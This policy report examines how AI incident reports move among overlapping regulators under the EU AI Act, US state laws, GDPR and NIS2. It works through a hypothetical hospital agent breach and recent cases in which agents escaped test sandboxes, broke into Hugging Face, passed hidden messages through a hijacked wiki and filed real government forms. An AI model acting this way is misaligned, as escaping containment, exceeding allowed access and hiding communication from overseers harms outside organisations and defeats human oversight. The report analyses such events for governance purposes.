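# Sharing AI Incident Information Among Overlapping Regulators

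## What is an AI incident report, and what is it for?

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm or broke a limit that people had set on it. The firm that built or ran the system usually writes the report and sends it to a government body. Airlines, nuclear plants and drug makers have filed such reports for decades. AI firms are newer to the practice, and their product is unusual because one model can be used in a hospital, a bank and a government office at the same time, in several countries. A single failure may therefore fall under the powers of several public bodies, which lawyers call overlapping jurisdiction. Each body may have a good reason to want the report, and some can punish the firm that sends it. The policy challenge is to get the information to everyone who needs it without giving firms a reason to hide incidents,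 report them late or stop looking for them.

### The basic terms

The word "incident" has no settled meaning in AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use and found them split over whether harm must have happened. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue to which anyone can submit a case, includes near harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, counts only events that led to harm. Laws tend to be narrower, and they differ from one another. The European Union's AI Act covers events such as a death, while California's list includes one event without any injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring and so raises the risk of a catastrophe. A definition broad enough for most purposes is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure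 or misuse causes harm or breaks a limit on the system.

A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Safety researchers value near misses mainly because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of the reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Those figures come from medicine, and the ratio for AI could be quite different. Governments have so far mostly let firms decide whether to report near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records no instrument with a binding duty to report them.

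The developer is the firm that builds an AI model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. A hospital that runs another firm's model to summarise patient notes is a deployer. A company that offers its own chatbot to the public is both. When the developer and deployer are separate, each often knows only part of what happened in an incident. If the summaries leave out an allergy, the hospital sees the patient fall ill, while the developer may hold the only records of how the model behaved. It is not always clear which of them should report. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together more than 400 people in May 2026 to discuss AI incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's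 term for advanced AI.

An authority is any public body that may receive a report, investigate an incident or impose a penalty. A regulator is an authority that can penalise the firm that reports to it. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and has no regulatory power. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, suggest that firms and employees may trust a body more when it cannot punish them. They add that a regulator may prefer not to hear about incidents that reflect badly on its own supervision.

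Reporting is mandatory when a law requires it and voluntary otherwise. A mandatory scheme needs a reporting threshold, which is the severity or type of event that triggers the duty to report. It also needs a reporting clock, which is the time the law allows for a report and the event from which that time is counted. The mandates in Wei and Heim's nine industries generally apply to severe harm, such as a death or a serious injury, while voluntary channels exist to collect reports of near misses and smaller faults.

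In a confidential reporting scheme, the people who run the channel know who reported but keep the reporter's identity from regulators and the public. If a report is anonymous, they don't know the name either, and may have nobody to ask when the account is unclear. Mandatory reports can also be confidential. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that European aviation law provides for both mandatory and voluntary reports and requires identifying details to be removed.

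### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

Most existing procedures for reporting computer problems assume an attacker. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, that covers what it calls control incidents. A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents (systems that can take actions on their own in pursuit of a goal) take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator limits the task or keeps humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An incident can meet this definition even if it affects nobody outside the firm.

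The three agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or the information on it is the target.

In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a case that fits the description of a control incident. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the firm had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy did not load, the model submitted the real form through the State Department's live website. The department received 20 unfinished visa applications this way, in May and August. No one had hacked the model, and the department said its systems were never compromised.

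Theft of a model is a plain cybersecurity incident, because an intruder copies the files from the developer's servers and the model does nothing. Prompt injection is also a cybersecurity incident. An attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent may then misbehave severely. Because the agent is following an adversary's directions, NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

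If an AI agent under test breaks into an outside company's computers without anyone directing it to, the agent's operator has had a control incident and the company has had a cybersecurity incident. Both organisations then have something to report about the same events, possibly to different authorities.

The line between control incidents and cybersecurity incidents is less clear than these examples suggest. The US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes violations of "acceptable use policies", so one could argue that even the visa applications were a minor cybersecurity incident for the State Department. Much AI harm also falls outside both categories. At NIST's May workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed a wider class of "AI-induced incidents", which, unlike control incidents, must involve harm. The class includes malfunctions, such as a chatbot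 that encourages a user's delusions, and misuse, such as a criminal getting help with a bioweapon. The chatbot may not have broken any control, and the criminal gave the instructions. A firm that reports only control incidents and cybersecurity incidents would therefore leave out some of the cases that the public worries about most.

### What a report is for

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), incident reports are useful for limiting further harm, exposing weak controls and guiding corrections. They do not remove hazards in advance. Reports with these aims could still ask for many different things, and Sidhu and colleagues list the purposes of AI incident reports, and the information each purpose requires, among the unsolved problems.

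In cybersecurity, governments have required incident reports without first settling what the reports are for. According to US government figures quoted in Healey (2026), *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, 22 federal agencies have cyber incident reporting requirements, with 13 separate forms and 10 websites among them, and only three of the agencies accept another's form. Healey argues that efforts to harmonise these rules will keep failing until governments work out what they want the reports for. Healey's framework starts with the action or decision that the information should drive, which then determines how soon the report must arrive and which fields it must contain.

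The framework applies fairly well to AI. An AI incident report can serve the six purposes below, each listed with the recipient, speed, detail and secrecy it seems to call for. The timings are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Purpose | Who needs it | How soon | What it must contain | How secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Whoever can stop the harm | Minutes to hours | What is happening, where, and whom to call | Responders only, while the danger lasts |
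| Warning others | Developers and deployers with the same weakness | Hours to days | How the failure works and how to block it | A trusted circle, if attackers could exploit the details |
| Learning causes | Investigators and safety engineers | Weeks to months | Logs, decisions, failed safeguards, what staff knew | Full account confidential, lessons public |
| Statistics | A body that collects from all firms | Monthly or yearly | A few fixed categories, the same for everyone | Totals public, single reports not |
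| Enforcement | Regulators, prosecutors, courts | Months, with evidence kept from the first day | Names, dates, proof of who knew what and when | Restricted during the case, often public after it |
| Informing victims and investors | People whom the event harmed; shareholders | Soon enough to act on | What happened, what it may cost them, what they can do | Open to those concerned, often to all |

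Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows how much these needs differ. In July 2026 one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. For emergency purposes, the police needed to know only that the tip was false, and they needed to know that day. They did not hear this until early October, because Anthropic had not detected the tip until late September. Hoefer reports that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months. An engineer at another AI firm would have had little use for that information and would have wanted to know how a model under test could reach a real police department. A statistician would have wanted the incident recorded under a category that every other firm also used.

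The most obvious conflict is between speed and detail. The Cyber Threat Alliance and the Institute for Security and Technology, two non-profit cybersecurity groups, led the drafting of a model reporting form for governments. Their *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2023) lists trend-spotting, warning, response and harm assessment as possible purposes of reporting, and notes that they require different degrees of detail. Firms can report little on a short deadline, but a fuller report on a long deadline comes too late to warn anybody. The usual compromise is to accept a brief report early and let the firm amend it. In its slides for the NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cautioned against timelines too short for thorough analysis.

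Detailed reports are also harder to make public. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. This protects privacy and suits statistical analysis, but a report without the narrative would be close to useless to an investigator. The paper therefore suggests different levels of detail for a public release, an attempt to reproduce the failure and a court case.

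Notices to victims are also a separate matter. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Miller (2021) complained that people often confuse three things: reporting a security incident to the government, notifying people that someone has accessed their personal data, and sharing information about threats. Miller was discussing cyber law, but an AI agent that leaks medical records while evading its controls could call for all three.

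### Why candour is expensive

Good administration can resolve some of these conflicts, for example by using staged forms or removing names from a database. The conflict between learning and enforcement is harder to resolve because both require the same facts. Hoefer writes that a candid report may contain what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. Anyone trying to prevent the next incident would want all of these facts, and so would a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew and when.

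Wei and Heim found that reporting systems with both goals are rare. They argue that the goals call for opposite designs. If a voluntary scheme meant for learning sends its reports straight to a regulator, the prospect of a fine can deter the people whose accounts the scheme needs. They suggest that governments may have to build separate systems. India's official guidelines move partway toward this by promising that reports to a national AI incident database will carry no threat of penalty. Among the twenty jurisdictions in the 2026 mapping study, only India treats the absence of a consequence as a deliberate choice.

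There is some evidence that requiring firms to report incidents to an enforcer can reduce harm, which is a reason for caution about removing penalties. Wei and Heim cite research on American states that made firms report cybersecurity incidents to the state attorney general, who can take them to court. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. The requirement may have deterred unsafe practices, as Wei and Heim suggest, but this is only one possible explanation, and complaints are an imperfect measure of theft. Even so, a scheme that protected every reporter from every consequence might lose this benefit.

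Overlapping jurisdiction makes the trade-off worse, because a firm has to consider where the first recipient will send its report. Starks (2026), in *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*, reported a complaint by Brett Leatherman, who runs the FBI's Cyber Division, that companies misunderstand what the bureau does with incident data, including what it shares with regulators. Leatherman may well be right about the bureau's practice, but a company decides what to disclose based on what it believes, so even a mistaken fear of onward sharing can keep it from reporting.

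Suppose that an AI agent leaks customer records and the developer reports the leak to a cybersecurity agency that has no power to fine it. If only that agency will read the report, the developer risks little by giving a full account. Now suppose the agency may share the report with a data protection regulator, an AI regulator and a financial regulator. Each may have a legitimate use for the facts, and one of them may be the only body able to help the customers. But each may also be able to impose its own penalty for the same leak, so the developer's lawyers will review the draft with all three regulators in mind, as well as any plaintiff who might later obtain a copy.

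## Which authorities can claim the same AI incident?

The number of authorities those lawyers must plan for depends on which laws cover the leak, and few of those laws are about AI. Most of the authorities that could demand a report after a serious incident are data protection offices, health regulators, cybersecurity agencies or securities regulators. Their rules usually apply whether a criminal, a broken server or an AI agent caused the incident. The duties below are law as of December 2026, though some have not yet taken effect.

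### Laws written for AI

The European Union and three American states have passed reporting duties specific to AI.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Threshold | Clock | Highest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
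| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to a national market surveillance authority or, for some, the AI Office | The same harms, without the Code's addition | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the incident | National law sets it; €15 million or 3% where the AI Office enforces | Probably no effect before December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
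| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | Begins 1 January 2027 |

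Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The article requires firms to report incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This includes American firms, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

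The Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show compliance, defines "undue delay" in days. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an unofficial copy from the Future of Life Institute, gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of storage), ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which could be weeks after the event. The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolution. The drafting chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 firms would have these obligations.

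The Code covers cybersecurity breaches, which matter a great deal for AI agents, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them. The European Commission has said that they count, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that its guidance isn't binding. A developer whose agent breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody can therefore argue that it owes no report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the best-known case of this kind was reportable but that future ones may not be. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves open.

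Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or ranks emergency patients. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave its start date as August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't name Article 73, but it covers the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the article probably has nothing to apply to yet, even if it is formally in force. Most systems already on the market at the new dates will stay outside the rules until their designs change significantly.

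The Digital Omnibus also redirected some future reports to the AI Office. A firm that develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will generally report there, and the office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the member state where the firm or its legal representative is located. AI in regulated products is an exception, so a report about an AI medical device would still go to a national authority. Some countries may not have one ready, since only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their AI Act authorities by June 2026, according to the trade news site Forkast.

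The three state laws share much of their wording. In the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a critical safety incident is any of four events:

- someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
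- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A single incident is "catastrophic" if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Engrossed* has the same figures, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same four kinds of event. The threshold for loss of control and for unauthorised access to a model's weights is one injury.

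State reporting deadlines differ in length and in what starts them. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours can also start when a developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same test for Illinois. New York's wording leaves less room for delay, because a firm has less control over when its engineers learn the facts than over when it formally decides that an event was an incident.

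The state fines are small for firms of this size. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Illinois can impose $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the same amounts for New York, where they apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers in New York must report but don't face this fine if they fail to. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum would be about $300 million.

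### Laws that apply whatever the cause

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required reports of personal data breaches since 2018. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must tell a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, compares this deadline with the 72 hours in the Illinois law. The controller must also tell the people in the records if the risk to them is high. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, reports breaches to the controller. The fine for failing to notify can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

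NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as health care and energy. They must send an early warning to a national cybersecurity authority or response team within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important organisations. Germany's version took effect in December 2025. An incident is significant under NIS2 if it causes, or is capable of causing, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people. Most of the other laws here require the harm to have happened.

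Medical-device rules apply to AI only when the software counts as a device. Software that reads scans usually counts, but an agent that books appointments usually doesn't. In the EU, a manufacturer must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Member states set the penalties. In the US, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the Food and Drug Administration, and hospitals have their own, shorter deadlines.

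HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, covers health-care providers, insurers and their contractors. A provider must notify patients without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovering a breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the provider must also notify the Department of Health and Human Services within the same period. Fines can reach about $2 million a year for repeated violations of one provision. Merken and Scarcella note that all 50 states also have breach-notification laws, whose requirements differ. Since January 2026, California has given firms 30 days to notify its residents.

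Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules also require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning important to investors. Companies make this determination themselves but may not unreasonably delay it. If a firm conceals known dangers in its AI products, the Federal Trade Commission can separately pursue it for deceptive conduct.

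### The voluntary federal channels

No American federal law specifically addresses AI incidents. In September 2026, Merken and Scarcella described a Senate proposal for a general duty of care and a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Congress appears to have passed neither. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires a company to report a breakout, in which an AI agent escapes the environment its developer meant it to stay in.

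The White House has tried to get incident information without a statute. In October 2026 its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it then asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to work out how labs should alert the government to hacks, breaches and similar events. It isn't clear what would happen to a developer that didn't disclose an incident, and without a law the demand looks more like political pressure than a legal duty.

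The day after Michael's assignment, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents, which also gives developers voluntary channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. These channels are open to the events that the state laws leave out, but developers face no penalty for not using them.

### One incident at a hospital

A hypothetical case shows how these duties combine. A company in California develops a frontier model and an agent that runs on it. A hospital group with sites in Germany and California uses the agent to arrange referrals. On Day 0 the agent can't find a patient's scan, so it breaks into the record system of a separate radiology company without being told to. It copies 2,000 patient records into a folder that hundreds of hospital employees can open. Of these records, 1,200 belong to patients in Germany and 800 to patients in California.

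On Day 1 the radiology company notices an intruder and shuts down its system. A patient at one of the German hospitals waits hours for a scan, and a treatable stroke causes lasting disability. On Day 6 the hospital group finds the folder, traces the break-in to the agent, and tells the developer about the intrusion and the injury.

| Who reports | Law and recipient | Latest date | Does the duty apply? |
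|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology company | NIS2: Germany's cybersecurity office | Day 2, Day 4, then about Day 34 | Yes, if the company is medium-sized or larger |
| Radiology company | GDPR: German data protection authority, and patients | Day 4 for the authority | Yes |
| Radiology company | HIPAA: US health department, patients, local media | Day 61 | Yes |
| Radiology company | California breach law: patients, then the state Attorney General | Day 31, then Day 46 | Arguable |
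| Radiology company | SEC rule: investors | Four business days after finding the incident material | Only if the company is public and the incident is material |
| Hospital group | NIS2: Germany's cybersecurity office | Day 2, Day 4, then about Day 34 | Arguable: the outage was in another company's system, but it disrupted treatment |
| Hospital group | GDPR and HIPAA: the same privacy authorities | Day 9 and Day 66 | Arguable: the records belonged to another company, but they ended up in the hospital's folder |
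| Hospital group | German medical-device rules: the federal device regulator | Immediately | Only if a medical device contributed |
| Developer | AI Act, Article 55 and the Code: AI Office | Day 11 for the breach, Day 21 for the injury | Yes |
| Developer | SB 53: California's Office of Emergency Services | Day 21 | Arguable |
| Developer | RAISE Act and SB 315: New York, and two Illinois authorities | Day 9 | Not before January 2027; then as arguable as SB 53 |
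| Developer | GDPR: the hospital group, as controller | Without undue delay | Only if the developer processes data for the hospital |
| Developer | EU medical-device rules: the German device regulator | Day 16 | Only if the agent is a medical device, which is unlikely |
| Developer | SEC rule: investors | Four business days after finding the incident material | Doubtful, even if the company is public |
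| Developer | AI Act, Article 73 | None | Not before December 2027 |
| Developer | NIST, NSA and CISA | None | Voluntary |

As of December 2026, eight public authorities, counting the SEC, have at least a possible claim to a report on the same AI incident, and New York and Illinois will add three more in January. About half of the claims are firm. The others depend on legal questions that have rarely come up and remain unsettled.

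The most important of these questions for the developer is whether this was a "loss of control" that "caused" an injury. New York's definitions don't explain "loss of control". The developer could argue that nobody lost control, because the hospital could switch the agent off at any time. It could also argue that the radiology company's decision to shut down its system caused the delay. Neither argument seems very strong, and an official could answer that an agent breaking into a medical system is just what the phrase is meant to cover. But both are good enough for a lawyer to advise waiting. They would help less in Brussels, because the Code covers harm to which a model led "directly or indirectly".

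California's breach law applies when an "unauthorized person" has acquired the data, and an AI agent is not a person. The radiology company would still be unwise to rely on that distinction, because hospital employees could also open the folder. The GDPR and HIPAA definitions avoid this problem by covering unauthorised access without specifying who or what gained it. The SEC's definition covers only events that endanger a company's own systems or the information on them, and here the developer's agent endangered somebody else's.

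The hospital group deployed the agent and knows most about the injury, but it doesn't have to file an AI-specific report because the state laws and Article 55 apply to developers. When the high-risk rules begin, deployers of high-risk systems will have to inform the provider and the authorities of serious incidents, though a referral agent may not be high-risk. Until then, the developer's reporting deadlines depend on whether and when the hospital chooses to notify it. If the hospital had waited until Day 30, the developer's first report to the AI Office would have been due on Day 35.

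The reports also arrive in an awkward order. By Day 4, the radiology company has told two German authorities about an unknown intruder, because it doesn't yet know that the intruder was an AI agent. The AI Office may hear nothing until Day 11, when it receives a report about a misbehaving model.

Reports to different authorities would share much of their content. Nearly every recipient needs the date and a description of what happened, and most also need to know who was affected and what the reporter has done about it. California and New York require little more. Their forms have four items, including the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Code has nine items, including the chain of events, the model's outputs and the inputs behind them, any safeguards that failed, and related patterns such as near misses. The GDPR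 adds the approximate numbers of people and records, and the SEC adds the likely financial effect.

Keeping several forms consistent is harder than copying a date into each one, because early facts change. If the radiology company first estimates 500 records and later finds 2,000, it must correct the figure with each authority. The developer may also have repeated the old number in its own report.

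### The same break-in without the harm

Suppose the agent breaks into the radiology company in the same way but reaches only a server with no patient data, and engineers remove it without interrupting any service. The GDPR, HIPAA and the state breach laws would no longer apply, because nobody's personal data was exposed. The device rules and the states' loss-of-control category would not apply either, because nobody was hurt. The states' deception category would apply only if the agent had deceived its own developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. NIS2 might still require the radiology company, but not the developer, to report the intrusion if it could have caused severe disruption.

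The developer's remaining reporting routes are the Code's five-day report for a serious cybersecurity breach and the voluntary channels in the United States. The five-day report depends on a disputed reading of the AI Act.

Real breakouts have mostly resembled this harmless version. Fischer and Presta write that none has clearly met the state laws' threshold, and that most of the reported attacks by rogue agents exposed no personal data. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly. The harmless break-in and the hospital disaster could have the same technical cause, and a report on the first might have helped to prevent the second, but under current American law the developer could keep the first to itself.

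## What happened when recent AI incidents reached several authorities?

In the best-known AI incident of 2026, OpenAI models got out of a cybersecurity test in July that should have kept them offline and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials and some private data but are not known to have injured anyone, so the incident resembles the harmless break-in more than the hospital disaster. Over the next three months, more incidents came to light at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Regulators learned of some within days, while outside researchers or a journalist first revealed others.

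### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates:

- **Late May:** agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this.
- **5 July:** after an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. It closes the routes it has found and restarts its cybersecurity tests.
- **11 July:** agents begin running code on Hugging Face's servers.
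- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion.
- **19 July:** a security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects this activity to Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its role publicly, having notified Hugging Face.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes a full technical report.

Hugging Face alerted the authorities before anyone knew whose models were responsible, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. As in the hospital example, the victim reported an unknown intruder before the developer came forward. Hugging Face may also have had a legal duty to report the loss of personal data, even without a human attacker, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026).

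Accounts differ on who found the problem. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, while HSF Kramer writes that the company became aware of it only after Hugging Face's disclosure. Both can be true, because OpenAI's alert came three days after that disclosure.

It is harder to say what OpenAI knew in May. According to OpenAI, one team had seen agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet when they shouldn't have, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was. The break-in at Hugging Face hadn't happened yet, but the May events would probably count as a control incident under the federal guidance of October 2026, and reporting them then might have done more good than any later report. The May events also show a weakness in reporting deadlines that start with a firm's "awareness" or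 "discovery", since it may not be obvious whose awareness counts.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but the exact date isn't public. The news article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI probably told the Commission on 20 or 21 July, well within the five days that the Code of Practice allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

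California officials said the incident fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Their assessment is consistent with the law's injury requirement.

The list of affected organisations kept growing. On 28 July, OpenAI said that its models had used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests, and that it was notifying the services' owners. By 1 October, the company had told more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The two counts may not measure the same thing, but an authority that closed its file in July would have had a poor idea of how many organisations needed a warning.

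### Has the EU opened an investigation?

News reports disagree on whether the EU opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they use the word "investigation" differently. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating the two companies, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Fischer and Presta likewise write that the AI Office opened an investigation. Also on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said only that the office had sent "Requests for Information" about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports both accounts. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found the documents insufficient.

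The Commission was still using the narrower description in December. After Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So the AI Office was looking into both firms but had not opened a formal case. The requests still carried some legal risk for the firms, because the Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information.

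The date of the requests is also uncertain. Stanciuc puts them in October, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. The office may have sent a general round of letters to developers in August, then asked about the break-ins in October.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Any case would then be mainly about how the firms contained their models. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI was late in telling the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. A developer can evidently report an incident promptly and still be penalized for the conduct it reported.

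### Did OpenAI have to report Hugging Face?

Herbosch argues that the AI Act required a report. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, calls the break-in the most consequential AI security incident so far, but thinks it probably falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Here too, it is unclear whether a break-in that injures nobody counts as a "serious incident".

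The testing exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. According to Faisal, Commission officials think the exemption stops protecting a developer once an escaped agent affects people outside the lab, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU.

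An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the intrusion, which supports the argument for exemption. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI's first statement described only the research model as "pre-release", so the exemption seems harder to apply to Sol's part in the incident.

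The Commission's reading seems more sensible to me as policy, but no court has tested it. OpenAI may have reported because it thought the law required it to, because it wanted good relations with the AI Office, or because it knew the story was about to become public.

### RubyGems, a German wiki and Medicare

OpenAI's other incidents took longer to become public. In May 2026 its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers made this public on 11 September and alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson then said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident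 report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly.

OpenAI had a decent argument that there was nothing serious to report if its description is right, but the case looks more like an attempted break-in if the researchers are right. The AI Office would need the agents' logs, which OpenAI holds, to tell which account is right.

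In the spring, OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers found this as well, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters had established that the company's leadership knew weeks earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. According to the same article, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki, but not when. Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported it. One of the two outlets may have misunderstood which incident the Commission was talking about. Without a public register of reports, or at least of their dates, outsiders can't easily determine whether OpenAI reported the incident.

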